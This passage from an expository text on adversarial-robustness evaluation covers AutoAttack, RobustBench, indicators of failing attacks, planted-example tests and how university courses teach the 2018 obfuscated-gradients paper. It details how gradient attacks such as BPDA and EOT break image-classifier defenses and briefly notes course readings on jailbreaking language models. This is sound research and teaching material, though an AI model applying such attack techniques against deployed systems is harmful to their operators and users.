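Before language models could write attacks, AutoAttack offered a simpler kind of automation by running the same fixed set of attacks on every model. Croce and Hein (2020) introduced it in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. They had found that even papers that tried to follow the 2019 guideline could overestimate robustness. They thought this happened because someone had to retune the attacks for every new defense, so they built a set that needs no tuning.

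### How AutoAttack works

PGD can fail if its step size is poorly chosen. Auto-PGD (APGD), the main component of AutoAttack, adjusts its step size as it runs. It starts with steps of twice the perturbation budget, which is enough to move a pixel from one limit to the other. In a run of 100 steps, it checks its progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the best loss has not improved since the last check and the step size was not halved at that check. After halving, it continues from the best point found so far. The attack searches widely at first and more finely later. When all the attacks used the same standard loss, APGD did better than the best of six versions of PGD on 32 of 43 models.

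That standard loss, cross-entropy, has a weakness of its own. Its gradient rounds to zero when a model is extremely confident, as it did with defensive distillation. Croce and Hein added a second loss, the Difference of Logits Ratio (DLR), that depends only on the relative sizes of the raw scores:

$$\mathrm{DLR}(x, y) = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i \ne y} z_i}{z_{\pi_1} - z_{\pi_3}}.$$

Here $z_y$ is the score of the correct class, and $z_{\pi_1}$ and $z_{\pi_3}$ are the highest and third-highest scores. If the scores are 10, 6 and 2 and the first class is correct, the loss is −(10 − 6)/(10 − 2) = −0.5. If a defense multiplies every score by 100, the loss is still −0.5, but the gradient of cross-entropy vanishes. On one CIFAR-10 network with 81.30% accuracy on unperturbed images, APGD reduced accuracy to 79.67% with cross-entropy and to 41.16% with a DLR loss.

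AutoAttack runs APGD with each loss and adds two other attacks. The Fast Adaptive Boundary attack (FAB) searches for the smallest change that alters the label. Square Attack is a black-box attack that tries random changes and uses no gradients. FAB and the DLR version of APGD each target nine wrong classes in turn. An image counts as misclassified if any of the four attacks succeeds.

### What the re-evaluation found

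Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack with the same settings on 49 deterministic models from recent papers. Measured accuracy was lower than the published figure for 48 of them, by more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight. For the remaining model it was 0.03 points higher, but the published figure came from an attack with 180 restarts that needed far more computation. For nine randomized models, AutoAttack averaged 20 gradients at each APGD step, as in EOT. Accuracy was lower than claimed for all nine, and by more than 10 points for seven.

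The results for four CIFAR-10 models show why a set of different attacks is useful.

| Model | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | FAB | Square Attack | All four | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pang and others (2020), without adversarial training | 89.48% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 35.82% | 0.00% | 31.4% |
| Chan and others (2020) | 2.06% | 0.53% | 58.13% | 71.43% | 0.26% | 15.5% |
| k-Winners-Take-All | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% | 52.4% |
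| Mądry and colleagues | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% | 47.04% |

The first model would seem almost immune if tested only with cross-entropy, and FAB never succeeded against k-Winners-Take-All. On the network of Mądry and colleagues, the results of the three gradient attacks are within half a point of each other, as expected if the gradients are sound. The MNIST results are less reassuring because Square Attack did at least as well as any gradient attack on all nine models, and under the 2019 guideline, a black-box attack that beats white-box attacks is a warning sign.

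Later researchers looked for faster or stronger automatic attacks. Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack*, started from an existing method that first pushes a model's scores in a random direction and then runs a gradient attack. They found that the successful directions followed a pattern that differed from model to model. Their attack records the useful directions in its first round and favors them in later ones. It also drops the images with the lowest loss, which are usually the hardest to attack, and uses the saved steps on the others. On each of nearly 50 models, it measured lower accuracy than earlier methods with about a tenth of the steps. However, the attack is "adaptive" in a narrower sense than in the 2019 guideline, because it adjusts only its starting points and its use of steps to the model.

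### RobustBench and the defenses it excludes

An earlier website, RobustML, collected claims about defenses and relied on outsiders to test them, but they did so too rarely to keep the site current. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) described a leaderboard that guarantees a minimum of testing, because its maintainers run AutoAttack themselves on each submitted network. A new entry needs a public paper, and its creators must share the trained network with the maintainers. The maintainers can temporarily list a model whose network hasn't been shared, but they mark its result as unverified. The perturbation budget in $\ell_\infty$ distance is 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet.

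RobustBench accepts only models that have generally nonzero gradients, always give the same output for the same input, and don't run an optimization loop before classifying. These rules exclude almost exactly the designs that caused shattered, stochastic, and vanishing or exploding gradients in 2018. According to Croce and colleagues, such designs usually make gradient attacks harder without making the model much more robust, and no standard attack works reliably on all of them. Each would need its own adaptive attack, which takes too long for a leaderboard. Croce and colleagues accepted that the rules could bias the leaderboard, because they considered reliable results more important than including every defense. They also promised to relax the rules if someone found a reliable standard test for the excluded designs.

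AutoAttack can overestimate the robustness of a model even when the model satisfies all three rules. k-Winners-Take-All satisfies them, and AutoAttack left it with 18.50% accuracy, while the finite-difference attack of Tramèr and colleagues had left only 0.16%. Croce and colleagues noticed that Square Attack had done much better than the gradient attacks, so they ran it from 30 random starts instead of one, and accuracy fell to 7.40%. AutoAttack now prints a warning when Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points beyond what the gradient attacks achieved. RobustBench also invites outsiders to submit results from adaptive attacks, partly so that new defenses do not become adapted to AutoAttack. A separate column reports the lowest accuracy anyone has found.

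*VanillaBench* (July 2026) calls RobustBench the most widely used standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness but criticizes it for leaving out undefended models, which would show how much a defense reduces ordinary accuracy. In April 2026, RobustBench's top CIFAR-10 entry was a 2024 network trained with 300 million synthetic images. It kept 73.71% accuracy under attack, compared with 66.56% for the best entry in 2021.

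The second entry shows how the column for adaptive results can change the ranking. MeanSparse adds an operation to the network in first place, and under AutoAttack this appeared to raise its accuracy from 73.71% to 75.28%. But RobustBench also lists a result from APGD combined with BPDA, which left MeanSparse with 73.10%, slightly less than the network has without the added operation. The same thing happened on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, where MeanSparse has 44.78% under AutoAttack and 42.25% with BPDA, while the network it builds on has 42.66%. If RobustBench used AutoAttack alone, MeanSparse would be in first place on both lists.

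### Six indicators of a failing attack

AutoAttack measures a model's robustness, while other tools check whether the attack is working. Pintor and colleagues developed automatic measurements that detect six common failures while an attack runs.

| Indicator | What triggers it | Suggested repair |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | The gradient is zero, or computing it causes an error | BPDA |
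| Unstable predictions | The loss changes by 10% or more, on average, at points very close to the image | EOT |
| Silent success | The attack found an adversarial example on the way but returned a different image that fails | Return the best image found |
| Incomplete optimization | The loss was still improving at the end | More steps or larger ones |
| Transfer failure | The attack fools a simplified copy of the model but not the real defense | A loss that covers the whole defense |
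| Unconstrained attack failure | The attack fails even without a limit on the change | A different loss |

The indicator for incomplete optimization shows how such a measurement works. In this version of the attack, a lower loss is better. Let $\hat{L}^{(i)}$ be the lowest loss the attack has reached by step $i$ of $n$. The indicator compares the improvement in the last $k$ steps with the improvement over the whole run:

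$$D(x) = \frac{\big|\hat{L}^{(n)} - \hat{L}^{(n-k)}\big|}{\max_i \hat{L}^{(i)} - \min_i \hat{L}^{(i)}}.$$

Pintor and colleagues set $k$ to 10 and raise the alarm if $D$ is at least 1%. Suppose a 20-step attack starts with a loss of 5, reaches 2 after ten steps and ends at 1. Then $D$ is (2 − 1)/(5 − 1), or 25%, so the attack stopped too early. If it runs for 100 steps instead and the loss falls from 0.21 to 0.20 over the last ten, $D$ is about 0.2% and there is no alarm.

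The ten-step attack on Ensemble Diversity is a real example, and it triggered the indicator on every image. With $k$ set to 10, any ten-step attack that makes progress will trigger the indicator, because the last ten steps are the whole run. With 100 steps, accuracy fell to 0%. An attack whose gradient is always zero would not trigger this indicator, because its loss never changes, but it would trigger the indicator for unavailable gradients.

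Silent success was a widespread programming fault. PGD can find an adversarial example and then move away from it. The PGD code in four popular attack libraries, including CleverHans, returned the last image even if an earlier one had fooled the model. An evaluation that used this code could count a successful attack as a failure.

Pintor and colleagues tested the indicators on seven defenses whose evaluations had failed, using 100 images for each. Every defense triggered at least one indicator. After the suggested repairs to the evaluations, accuracy fell from between 32% and 95% to between 0% and 9%. An undefended network and an adversarially trained one, both with sound evaluations, triggered no indicators. The repairs still took human work, because a program can insert BPDA or increase the number of steps but cannot easily find a better loss for an unfamiliar defense.

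The results are harder to interpret for six strong models, five of them from RobustBench. Even with no limit on how much it could change an image, APGD failed on at least two of ten images for every model. Pintor and colleagues called these evaluations unreliable, but they reported no stronger attack on these models, so it is unclear how much the models' measured accuracy would change at the normal limit. An evaluation that triggers none of the indicators may still be faulty, because they cover only known kinds of failure.

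### Planting an adversarial example

A critic usually has to break a defense to show that its evaluation was wrong. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, contrast this with mathematics, where a critic can reject a proof by pointing to a faulty line, without disproving the theorem. They wanted a similar way to reject an evaluation. Their test changes the defended model to guarantee that an adversarial example exists, then checks whether the original attack finds it.

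The test keeps all of the network except its last layer. For each test image, it draws one group of random images well inside the perturbation budget and another exactly at its limit. It then trains a new last layer to label the inner group 0 and the outer group 1. If the new layer separates the groups perfectly, every image in the outer group is an adversarial example for the original image. If it doesn't, the test skips the image. The score is the share of images on which the attack succeeds, and an attack needs at least 0.95 to pass.

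The rounding defense from the worked example of BPDA can illustrate this test. The input is 0.43 and the budget is 0.03. The inner group might be numbers between 0.42 and 0.44, which all round to 0.4, and the outer group might be 0.46, which rounds to 0.5. The new last layer labels 0.4 as 0 and 0.5 as 1, which makes 0.46 a planted adversarial example. PGD gets a gradient of zero, so it stays at 0.43 and fails the test, while BPDA moves the input to 0.46 and passes. Random guessing would usually pass too, because about one in six numbers within the budget rounds to 0.5, and 20 guesses would find one about 97% of the time. Passing such an easy test is therefore weak evidence that an attack is sound.

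Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to 13 published defenses, and the original attacks on 11 of them failed. Other researchers had already broken nine of those 11, and the failed tests led to breaks of the other two. One was a training method by Anindya Sarkar and others, whose original attack scored 0.04 on the test. The evaluation code had let some of the network's internal statistics change during the attack. After Zimmermann and colleagues froze these statistics and raised the PGD steps from 20 to 75, the attack scored 1.0 and the defense's accuracy fell from 60.15% to at most 1%. The other defense was a detector whose inventors had attacked only the classifier. An attack that also imitated the internal features of a harmless image reduced robust accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

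Detectors need two versions of the test, and a sound attack should pass both. In the first, the attack has to find a planted example that the detector accepts. An attack that ignores the detector could pass this version if the detector rarely rejects inputs, so in the second, the attack has to find an example that the detector rejects.

Two faulty evaluations passed the test. In one, the attack code worked correctly, but the researchers had set it to move away from the model's prediction instead of the true label. When the model was already wrong, the attack sometimes corrected the prediction. The test could not detect this because its modified classifier always classifies the original image correctly. In the other, the planted examples were so easy to find that random guessing succeeded more than 75% of the time.

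The test's weakest point is that researchers can adjust its difficulty. Zimmermann and colleagues recommend starting with the hardest version and making it easier until the attack almost always succeeds. A researcher who wants to pass can therefore keep making the test easier, and only the comparison with random guessing shows whether the result is still meaningful. The test also assumes an ordinary last layer, so defenses without one need their own version. Still, it can reveal previously undescribed faults because it checks only whether the attack works, not why it fails.

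### Faulty attack code and unequal budgets

A downloaded implementation of a well-known attack may differ from the original. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) compared 102 implementations of 20 gradient attacks, taken from six libraries and from the attacks' inventors. It limited each attack to a combined total of 2,000 forward and backward passes through the model per image. Papers often compare attacks by their number of steps instead, which is unfair because some attacks need more passes per step or restart several times.

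The comparison uses the graph of accuracy against perturbation budget. A good attack lowers the area under this graph, and combining the best result for each image across all the attacks gives the lowest known area. An attack's "optimality" is the reduction it achieves as a share of the reduction achieved by the combined results. Suppose the area is 90 units before any attack succeeds, 30 for the combined results and 45 for one attack. That attack removed 45 of a possible 60 units, so its optimality is 75%. None of the attacks reached 100%, which supports combining several.

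APGD was among the best attacks, but only in some implementations. For one distance measure on CIFAR-10, its optimality was 90.9% in the library AdvLib and about 26% in ART, another popular library. Cinà and colleagues repeat these figures in *Evaluating the Evaluators* as a warning to check attack code before relying on it. The gap arose because ART restarts the attack five times by default, whereas AdvLib runs it once, so the ART version used up its 2,000 passes before it had tried smaller changes. With no limit on computation, the extra restarts should do no harm, so the low score reflects the limit as much as the code.

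An attack's original code sometimes performed worse than another implementation. On ImageNet, the original APGD code scored 36.2% and 39.1% for two distance measures, while AdvLib's version scored 95.9% and 97%. The original used cross-entropy by default, while AdvLib used DLR, the loss that Croce and Hein had designed to avoid the weakness of cross-entropy. The audit also found five programming errors, including some that made an attack crash. A weak default setting is harder to notice than a crash because it still produces an ordinary-looking result, which makes the defense look stronger than it is.

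### A minimum test that can become the only test

Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as a minimum test for every new defense, not as a final verdict. Their results support this use, since AutoAttack would have given a better estimate of robustness than the inventors' own evaluation for nearly every model they tried. With AutoAttack, inventors who hope the attack will fail don't choose its settings, and different defenses get comparable numbers. It is also easy to teach, since a student can run the whole RobustBench evaluation with one line of code.

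AutoAttack's attacks are public and never change, so a defense can stop them without being robust, as Tramèr and colleagues had warned. Even an honest researcher who tries many ideas and keeps the ones that score well on AutoAttack will tend to keep those that happen to obstruct it. The evaluation then has the same problem as earlier static ones, even with better attacks. MeanSparse is the clearest example on the leaderboard, although nothing suggests that its inventors set out to mislead. An automated evaluation also repeats any mistake for every model it tests. DeepSec, a platform from 2019, tested 13 defenses against 16 attacks, but Carlini criticized it for reporting average results across the attacks instead of the worst result.

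The size of AutoAttack's error depends on the defense. For ordinary adversarially trained networks, it seems to be small. The best adaptive result for the leading CIFAR-100 network is only 0.01 points below AutoAttack's, and MeanSparse lost between two and three points. For k-Winners-Take-All, AutoAttack was wrong by more than 18 points. RobustBench keeps out most defenses of that kind, so AutoAttack's good record there is little evidence that it works on them. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review with its own testing software, calls reliable evaluation "contested and evolving" and cites work showing that even TRADES, a trusted variant of adversarial training, can mask gradients under some training settings.

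Some recent papers treat AutoAttack as if it covered the whole guideline. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) lists adaptive attacks among the checklist's requirements and then presents AutoAttack as the response, although AutoAttack contains no attack designed for a particular defense. Others run only some of AutoAttack's attacks. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) leaves out FAB because it was much less effective on the models under test, and uses only a quarter of the test images. Its reported accuracies are about 0.5 points higher than the leaderboard's. This difference matters little for comparisons within the paper, but it can be larger than the gap between neighboring leaderboard entries.

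Researchers can check whether AutoAttack is strong enough for a particular defense by putting AutoAttack through the test with planted examples. Zimmermann and colleagues did this with attacks from AutoAttack on two of the 13 defenses they studied. The attacks had greatly reduced the accuracy of both defenses but still failed the test, so a stronger attack probably exists.

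## The lesson in syllabuses, textbooks and reading lists

At least one university class discussed the 2018 paper months before a conference published it that July. Since then, teachers have used it in two ways. Some present it as an episode in the history of attacks and defenses, in which three outside researchers broke seven of nine proposed defenses and adversarial training survived. Others teach it as a method for recognizing a failing attack and designing a better one for an unfamiliar defense. Published syllabuses mostly show the first approach, and many recent ones leave the paper out.

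### Two seminars in early 2018

The five students of Team Gibbon wrote up the third class of the Virginia seminar, which covered four papers. The first two were on defensive distillation and the attack by Carlini and Wagner that broke it. The class then covered the 2018 paper, which broke seven more defenses, and a paper on adversarial training, a defense that held up.

The notes explain the three kinds of obfuscated gradients, the attack for each, and four of the five warning signs, leaving out the one about larger budgets. They add that every defense with obfuscated gradients in the study failed at least one of the tests, so the inventors could have found the problem by running the tests themselves. But Athalye and colleagues presumably chose the tests with these defenses in mind, so this is weak evidence that the tests would catch the problem in new defenses. In explaining adversarial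 training, the notes assign the fast gradient sign method to the attacker's half of the problem and mistakenly assign PGD to the defender's half, when PGD solves the attacker's half.

The University of Washington's *CSE 590Y (Security Seminar), with Adversarial Deep Learning Focus* ran that same winter, for people who did not necessarily work in machine learning. Its organizers asked presenters to discuss both strengths and weaknesses, but added "Please be positive!" and told them to think about why a paper might have been accepted and how others could build on it. The advice was reasonable for a friendly discussion, but acceptance was poor evidence that winter that a defense worked, because ICLR had just accepted all seven of the defenses that Athalye and colleagues broke. Under the guideline a year later, researchers were to try as hard as they could to prove their own defenses ineffective.

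### Broken defenses on later reading lists

Some courses went on assigning the defenses without the paper that broke them. *Seminar III* (Yalavarthi, 2019), an agenda for a master's seminar at the University of Hildesheim, lists 20 papers for students to present. Students were to present PixelDefend and thermometer encoding on one afternoon in January 2020, and the input transformations of Guo and his coauthors two weeks later. The attacks on all three defenses had been public for almost two years by then, but the 2018 paper is not on the agenda. A presenter may still have mentioned it.

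The University of Idaho's *CS 502* (2020) requires the Defense-GAN paper in its week on generative models, although Jalal and colleagues had already broken that defense almost completely. In the week on defenses, the required papers are a survey and *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, while the paper by Mądry and colleagues is optional. Students may have learned about obfuscated gradients from the survey, but the reading list omits the 2018 paper, the 2019 guideline and the 2020 case studies.

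Other courses paired the 2018 paper with the one by Mądry and colleagues. Columbia University assigned both in the fourth week of a 2021 course that later covered testing and verifying neural networks. The CISPA Helmholtz Center, a German research institute for information security, included both in two courses. Its summer 2023 seminar, *Topics in Adversarial Machine Learning*, began with a week on "Adversarial Examples & Robustness Evaluation". The seminar appears to have asked everyone to read both papers and to have offered the 2020 case studies and the AutoAttack paper as extra reading for the presenters. For a lecture course the following winter, CISPA's *Course Schedule* lists both papers as supplementary but highly recommended.

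This pairing is useful because students see a claim that held up next to seven that did not. But they could come away remembering only that adversarial training works and other defenses don't, which is a result about particular defenses from 2018. The way Athalye and colleagues tested those defenses is the more lasting lesson.

### Courses in 2025 and 2026

*Readings*, the paper list for a spring 2025 security course at the University of California, Irvine, includes both the 2018 paper and the 2020 case studies. They appear in the first of three sessions on machine learning, after weeks on buffer overflows, malware and connected devices. Students write about 400 words on each required paper, including its weaknesses. The order is sometimes odd, with the attack by Carlini and Wagner coming a session before defensive distillation, the defense it broke. A later session pairs Blacklight, a 2022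 defense that looks for suspicious series of queries, with a 2023 paper that found such defenses insecure.

The schedule for *Security and Privacy of Machine Learning, Fall 2025*, a course at National Taiwan University, lists the 2018 paper in the second week, along with the paper by Mądry and colleagues and two newer papers on robustness. Students choose which papers to critique, and only their ten best critiques count, so they can pass without reading the 2018 paper. Much of the rest of the course is about language models.

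Recent courses at other universities cover adversarial examples without assigning any of the three texts. Northeastern University's *CY 4100* (2025) requires the 2016 attack paper by Carlini and Wagner for its class on evasion, then spends most of its time on language models. Columbia University's *COMS 4995* (2026) assigns one of the earliest papers on adversarial examples in neural networks, by Szegedy and others, and then two chapters of a technical report on GPT-4. A fall 2026 seminar at Swarthmore College assigns an early attack paper by Goodfellow and others and the paper by Mądry and colleagues.

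The gap matters most in *IST 597* (2026), a graduate seminar at Penn State. Its session on defenses covers three papers on adversarial training: the one by Mądry and colleagues, one on a faster version that trains on single-step examples, and TRADES. Single-step training can mask gradients, and so can TRADES under some settings, but students read about both without the obfuscated-gradients paper, which explains how to detect masking.

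*CMPT 479/982 (Summer 2026): AI in Security*, a seminar at Simon Fraser University in Canada, pairs an attack that changes a single pixel with a defense designed against it. Because the defense targets one known attack, it is a natural case for the guideline's question about what an attacker would do next, but the guideline is not on the reading list.

### AI safety courses

Courses on AI safety teach some of the same ideas through language models. In Princeton University's *COS 598A* (2025), the first week on robustness covers how to evaluate its limits. The suggested readings include a paper on breaking the safety training of leading language models with simple adaptive attacks, and another reporting that defenses fail against people who spread an attack over several messages. Two months later, Carlini gave a guest lecture in a session on what can go wrong with safety evaluations. The background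 reading was *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, which he wrote with Tramèr and others.

Ege Cakar, a Harvard student, took notes on a similar class in Boaz Barak's AI safety seminar. The readings were two papers on attacking language models, chapters from a security engineering textbook, and a report on protecting model weights from theft. According to one of the papers, the failure of current attacks does not prove that a model is safe. Barak made the same point in the lecture, calling any attack result a lower bound on what attacks can achieve. For the same reason, measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on true robust accuracy.

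Barak used the history of MD5 to show how an attack can improve. MD5 computes a short fingerprint of a file, and it becomes unreliable if someone can make two files with the same fingerprint. Researchers found a weakness in one of its components in 1993, two years after MD5 was designed. In 2004, they could produce two matching files in an hour on a cluster of computers, and by 2006 this took a minute on a laptop. Many people had dismissed the early attacks as academic, but in 2012 malware called Flame used the technique to forge a Microsoft certificate.

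Carlini then told the class that all current security evaluations in machine learning are ill-defined. A cryptographer could not publish a cipher on the evidence that several people on Twitter had tried for a few hours to break it, he said, but machine learning accepts evidence of about that kind. He compared what three fields call secure and broken:

| Field | Secure | Broken |
|---|---|---|
| Cryptography | $2^{128}$ | $2^{127}$ |
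| Computer systems | $2^{32}$ | $2^{20}$ |
| Machine learning | $2^1$ | $2^0$ |

The numbers are roughly how many attempts an attacker needs. Cryptographers consider a system broken if an attack saves half the work, even if the remaining work would take longer than the universe will last, whereas in machine learning a defense can pass as secure when an attack works half the time. The comparison is a deliberate exaggeration, but it shows why 50% accuracy under attack would not reassure a security engineer.

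BlueDot Impact, which runs online courses on AI safety, spends much less time on the subject. Its *Unit 5* covers robustness, unlearning and control in an hour and 40 minutes of reading. The unit's resources on robustness include an illustrated introduction and a paper on attacking language models.

### What fifteen courses assign

In the table, "2018", "2019" and "2020" stand for the obfuscated-gradients paper, the evaluation guideline and the case studies of adaptive attacks.

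| Course | Term | Level or type | Texts | Status | Beside or instead of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Gibbon, Virginia | Early 2018 | Seminar | 2018 | Covered in class | Distillation, its break, Mądry |
| Yalavarthi, Hildesheim | Winter 2019–20 | Master's seminar | None | – | Three defenses broken in 2018, Mądry |
| University of Idaho | Fall 2020 | Directed study | None | – | Defense-GAN (required), Mądry (optional) |
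| Columbia University | Fall 2021 | Graduate | 2018 | Assigned | Mądry |
| CISPA, seminar | Summer 2023 | Seminar | 2018, 2020 | Probably required (2018) and extra (2020) | Mądry, AutoAttack |
| CISPA, lectures | Winter 2023–24 | Lecture course | 2018 | Recommended | Mądry |
| UCI | Spring 2025 | Security course | 2018, 2020 | Listed | Carlini and Wagner |
| Princeton University | Spring 2025 | Advanced seminar | None | – | Attacks on language models |
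| NTU | Fall 2025 | Lectures and student talks | 2018 | Student's choice | Mądry, two newer papers |
| Northeastern University | Fall 2025 | Undergraduate | None | – | Carlini and Wagner (required) |
| Cakar, Harvard | About 2025 | Seminar | None | – | Attacks on language models, security engineering |
| Columbia University | Spring 2026 | Lectures and project | None | – | Szegedy, GPT-4 report |
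| *IST 597*, Penn State | Spring 2026 | Graduate seminar | None | – | Mądry, two later training methods |
| SFU | Summer 2026 | Undergraduate and graduate | None | – | One-pixel attack and a defense |
| Swarthmore | Fall 2026 | Undergraduate seminar | None | – | Goodfellow, Mądry |

This sample of fifteen courses is small and not representative, since it contains only courses with public reading lists or class notes, and ten are in the United States. Six list the 2018 paper and two list the 2020 case studies. Only two of the nine courses from 2025 and 2026 list the 2018 paper, and none of the four from 2026 does. This fits the shift toward language models visible in the later courses' schedules, but it does not prove a decline, because the later courses are not the same ones as the earlier courses and often cover a broader subject.

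None of the fifteen includes the guideline. One likely reason is that these courses are built around papers with a new result to present and criticize, while the guideline is mostly advice. Students may still encounter it elsewhere, such as in lecture slides or project instructions.

### Carlini's reading list

From time to time, people emailed Carlini to ask how to start studying adversarial machine learning, so Carlini (2018) published a reading list, which he last updated in November 2019. He also linked to an unfiltered list of more than 1,000 papers. The longest version of his own selection groups the papers into topics and names the topics a reader should finish first. One path through it runs as follows:

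1. Preliminary papers
2. Attacks
3. Transferability
4. Detecting adversarial examples
5. Defenses (2), which includes the paper by Mądry and colleagues
6. Attacks (2), which includes the 2018 paper
7. Defenses (3), which includes a defense for MNIST from later in 2018

Attacks appear both before and after defenses. The earlier attacks teach general techniques that a reader needs to understand what a defense is meant to stop. The later ones depend on knowing the defenses, because BPDA makes little sense to someone who has not seen a preprocessor that removes the gradient. An adaptive evaluation also starts with the defense and then moves to the attack.

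Readers who follow the list also learn how earlier defenses failed before they move on to newer ones. When they reach the MNIST defense, they can ask whether its evaluation would have caught the problems of 2018. They have to think of that question themselves, though, because the list orders the papers but sets no tasks. Tramèr and colleagues later used a similar order within each case study, but paused to let readers think of an attack.

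Few syllabuses follow this order. Most that assign the 2018 paper put it in the same week as adversarial training, one of the defenses it failed to break, and leave out the defenses it did break. The Hildesheim agenda lists three of the broken defenses but not the attack that broke them. The Virginia class came closest, covering distillation and then the attack that broke it, but it covered the other broken defenses only through the 2018 paper.

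### The textbook explanation

*Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) is a textbook based on a course at the University of Tübingen. It defines obfuscated gradients as the 2018 paper does, including the three types, and reprints the table of results for all nine defenses. It adds that a broken gradient does not guarantee robustness, because another algorithm may still find an adversarial example that PGD misses.

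The most useful part is a worked explanation based on the input transformations of Guo and his coauthors. It takes a reader through three cases:

- **The transformation is differentiable**, like cropping or rescaling. The attacker computes the gradient through the whole system as usual.
- **The transformation is not differentiable**, like JPEG compression. The attacker uses a straight-through estimator, which is BPDA with the identity function.
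- **The transformation is random.** The attacker uses EOT.

Short programs accompany the second and third cases. In the JPEG program, the forward pass compresses and decompresses the image, and the backward pass returns the incoming gradient unchanged. The EOT program samples transformations, averages their gradients and adds the average to the image. It doesn't limit the size of the change, so a student would have to add a step size and a projection to turn it into PGD.

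A reader could apply these cases to a new preprocessor by asking whether it is differentiable and whether it is random. But the explanation leaves out the warning signs a reader would need to recognize when to be suspicious of an attack. It also defines exploding and vanishing gradients without showing how to get past them.

The next part of the chapter shows why the warning signs matter. Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT), a 2019 defense, randomly picks several of 25 transformations in ten groups, including swirls, noise and contrast changes, and applies them in random order. Mucsányi and colleagues call it one of the best defenses "even in 2023". Their evidence is a graph from BaRT's inventors, in which the defense keeps much of its accuracy against PGD and against EOT with 10 or 40 samples.

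That evidence is a failed attack, which by their own explanation guarantees nothing. They argue that an attack is very hard to prepare because there are so many possible sequences, such as the 30,240 ways to choose and order five transformations out of ten. But Xie and his coauthors had made a similar argument about the 12,528 combinations in their random resizing defense, and EOT still reduced its accuracy to zero. BaRT's transformations are stronger and more varied, so the same attack may not work as easily. Finding out whether BaRT is robust would require designing an attack for it and checking that the attack itself works.

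Mucsányi and colleagues end the chapter with a timeline of attacks and defenses from 2014 to 2019. For the years since 2020, they advise researchers to stop the "cat-and-mouse game", which they consider a dead end, and to work on defenses with proofs or on more realistic threats. This is a defensible choice of research topic, but it doesn't replace learning to evaluate defenses, because the proof method they explain in detail covers only two-layer networks and a realistic attacker can adapt too.

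### Threat models in lecture slides

*Robustness* is a 2022 lecture that Jeong, Tack and Kim prepared for a course on recent advances in deep learning at KAIST, a South Korean university. Before they show any attack, they divide the threat model into the adversary's goals, capabilities and knowledge, as the guideline does. They illustrate goals with malware, where an attacker wants a malicious program to look harmless but seldom wants a harmless one to look malicious. They also adopt Kerckhoffs' principle and define two measures of robustness, the worst loss within the budget and the average distance to the nearest adversarial example. Both are usually infeasible to compute exactly, which they call the heart of the problem.

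The slides on threat models credit several other sources but not the guideline, so students might not learn that it also contains a checklist. The slides use the term "gray-box", which the guideline avoids, for cases between full access and no access. However, they list what an attacker in those cases might have, such as a limited number of queries or the training data, which is the kind of detail the guideline recommends.

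Jeong and colleagues call the seven broken ICLR defenses "fake" and say they aim to obfuscate gradients instead of removing adversarial examples. This description is easy to remember, but it suggests that the inventors meant to hide the gradients. Athalye and colleagues were careful to include defenses that hide them unintentionally, and a student who looks only for deliberate tricks may miss accidental obfuscation in their own work.

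The slides attribute the breaks to "3 simple tricks": BPDA, EOT and reparameterization. But reparameterization did not break any of the defenses as implemented, and an ordinary attack optimized for high confidence broke the neighbor-distance detector. The slides also describe two of AutoAttack's four attacks as black-box, but one of them, FAB, uses gradients, so a student who relied on the slides would overestimate how well AutoAttack works against masked gradients.

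The lecture teaches part of the method as well as the episode. It advises researchers to run sanity checks, look for the warning signs and do their best to show that a defense is real.

### Where courses teach a method

Biggio told WIRED in 2018 that the field had no agreed method for evaluating security. His University of Cagliari course, *Machine Learning Security* (2025), now makes the clearest commitment to teaching evaluation as a skill. Its objectives are for students to learn to "properly evaluate the adversarial robustness" of a model, and to design robust models and test them on standard datasets. Maura Pintor, who led the work on indicators of attack failure, is one of the teaching assistants.

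Several other courses teach habits that would help with any evaluation. At Princeton, two students defend a paper in a debate and two criticize it. Critics who find the experiments unconvincing must say which experiment is missing. Swarthmore advises students to note each paper's threat model, its assumptions and one thing they would test. SFU devotes its last week of papers to research method, with readings on common mistakes in machine learning for security and on whether published results can be reproduced. Columbia's 2026 course includes a session on designing experiments.

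These habits are more general than the lesson of 2018, so a student who has them might ask for a stronger attack on a defense but still not know about BPDA, the planted adversarial examples or the check on the number of steps. A student who has read only the 2018 paper has the opposite problem, because its examples are image defenses and many of today's courses are about language models. The Princeton debate comes close to combining the general habits with the 2018 lesson when students choose a defense paper, because the critics then have to name the attack its inventors should have tried.

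## Exercises in which students break defenses

A critic in the Princeton debate has to name a missing attack but doesn't have to make it work. Making it work is often the hard part, because the defense's code may not run, the gradient may be useless for an unexpected reason, or a mistake in the attack may make the defense look strong. Readers learn little of this from papers about attacks, so Carlini recorded his screen during a whole attack. Viewers see him tune the attack, try improvements that don't help, and check his adversarial examples on a fresh copy of the defense's code before he calls the defense broken.

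Athalye and Carlini (2018) ended their ICML talk by advising researchers to learn to break defenses before trying to build them. They argued that someone who can't break the best existing defenses is unlikely to improve on them. They also quoted the cryptographer Bruce Schneier's remark that anyone can create an algorithm they can't break themselves. If a researcher has never broken anyone else's defense, their failure to break their own is weak evidence that it works.

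### Google's self-study course

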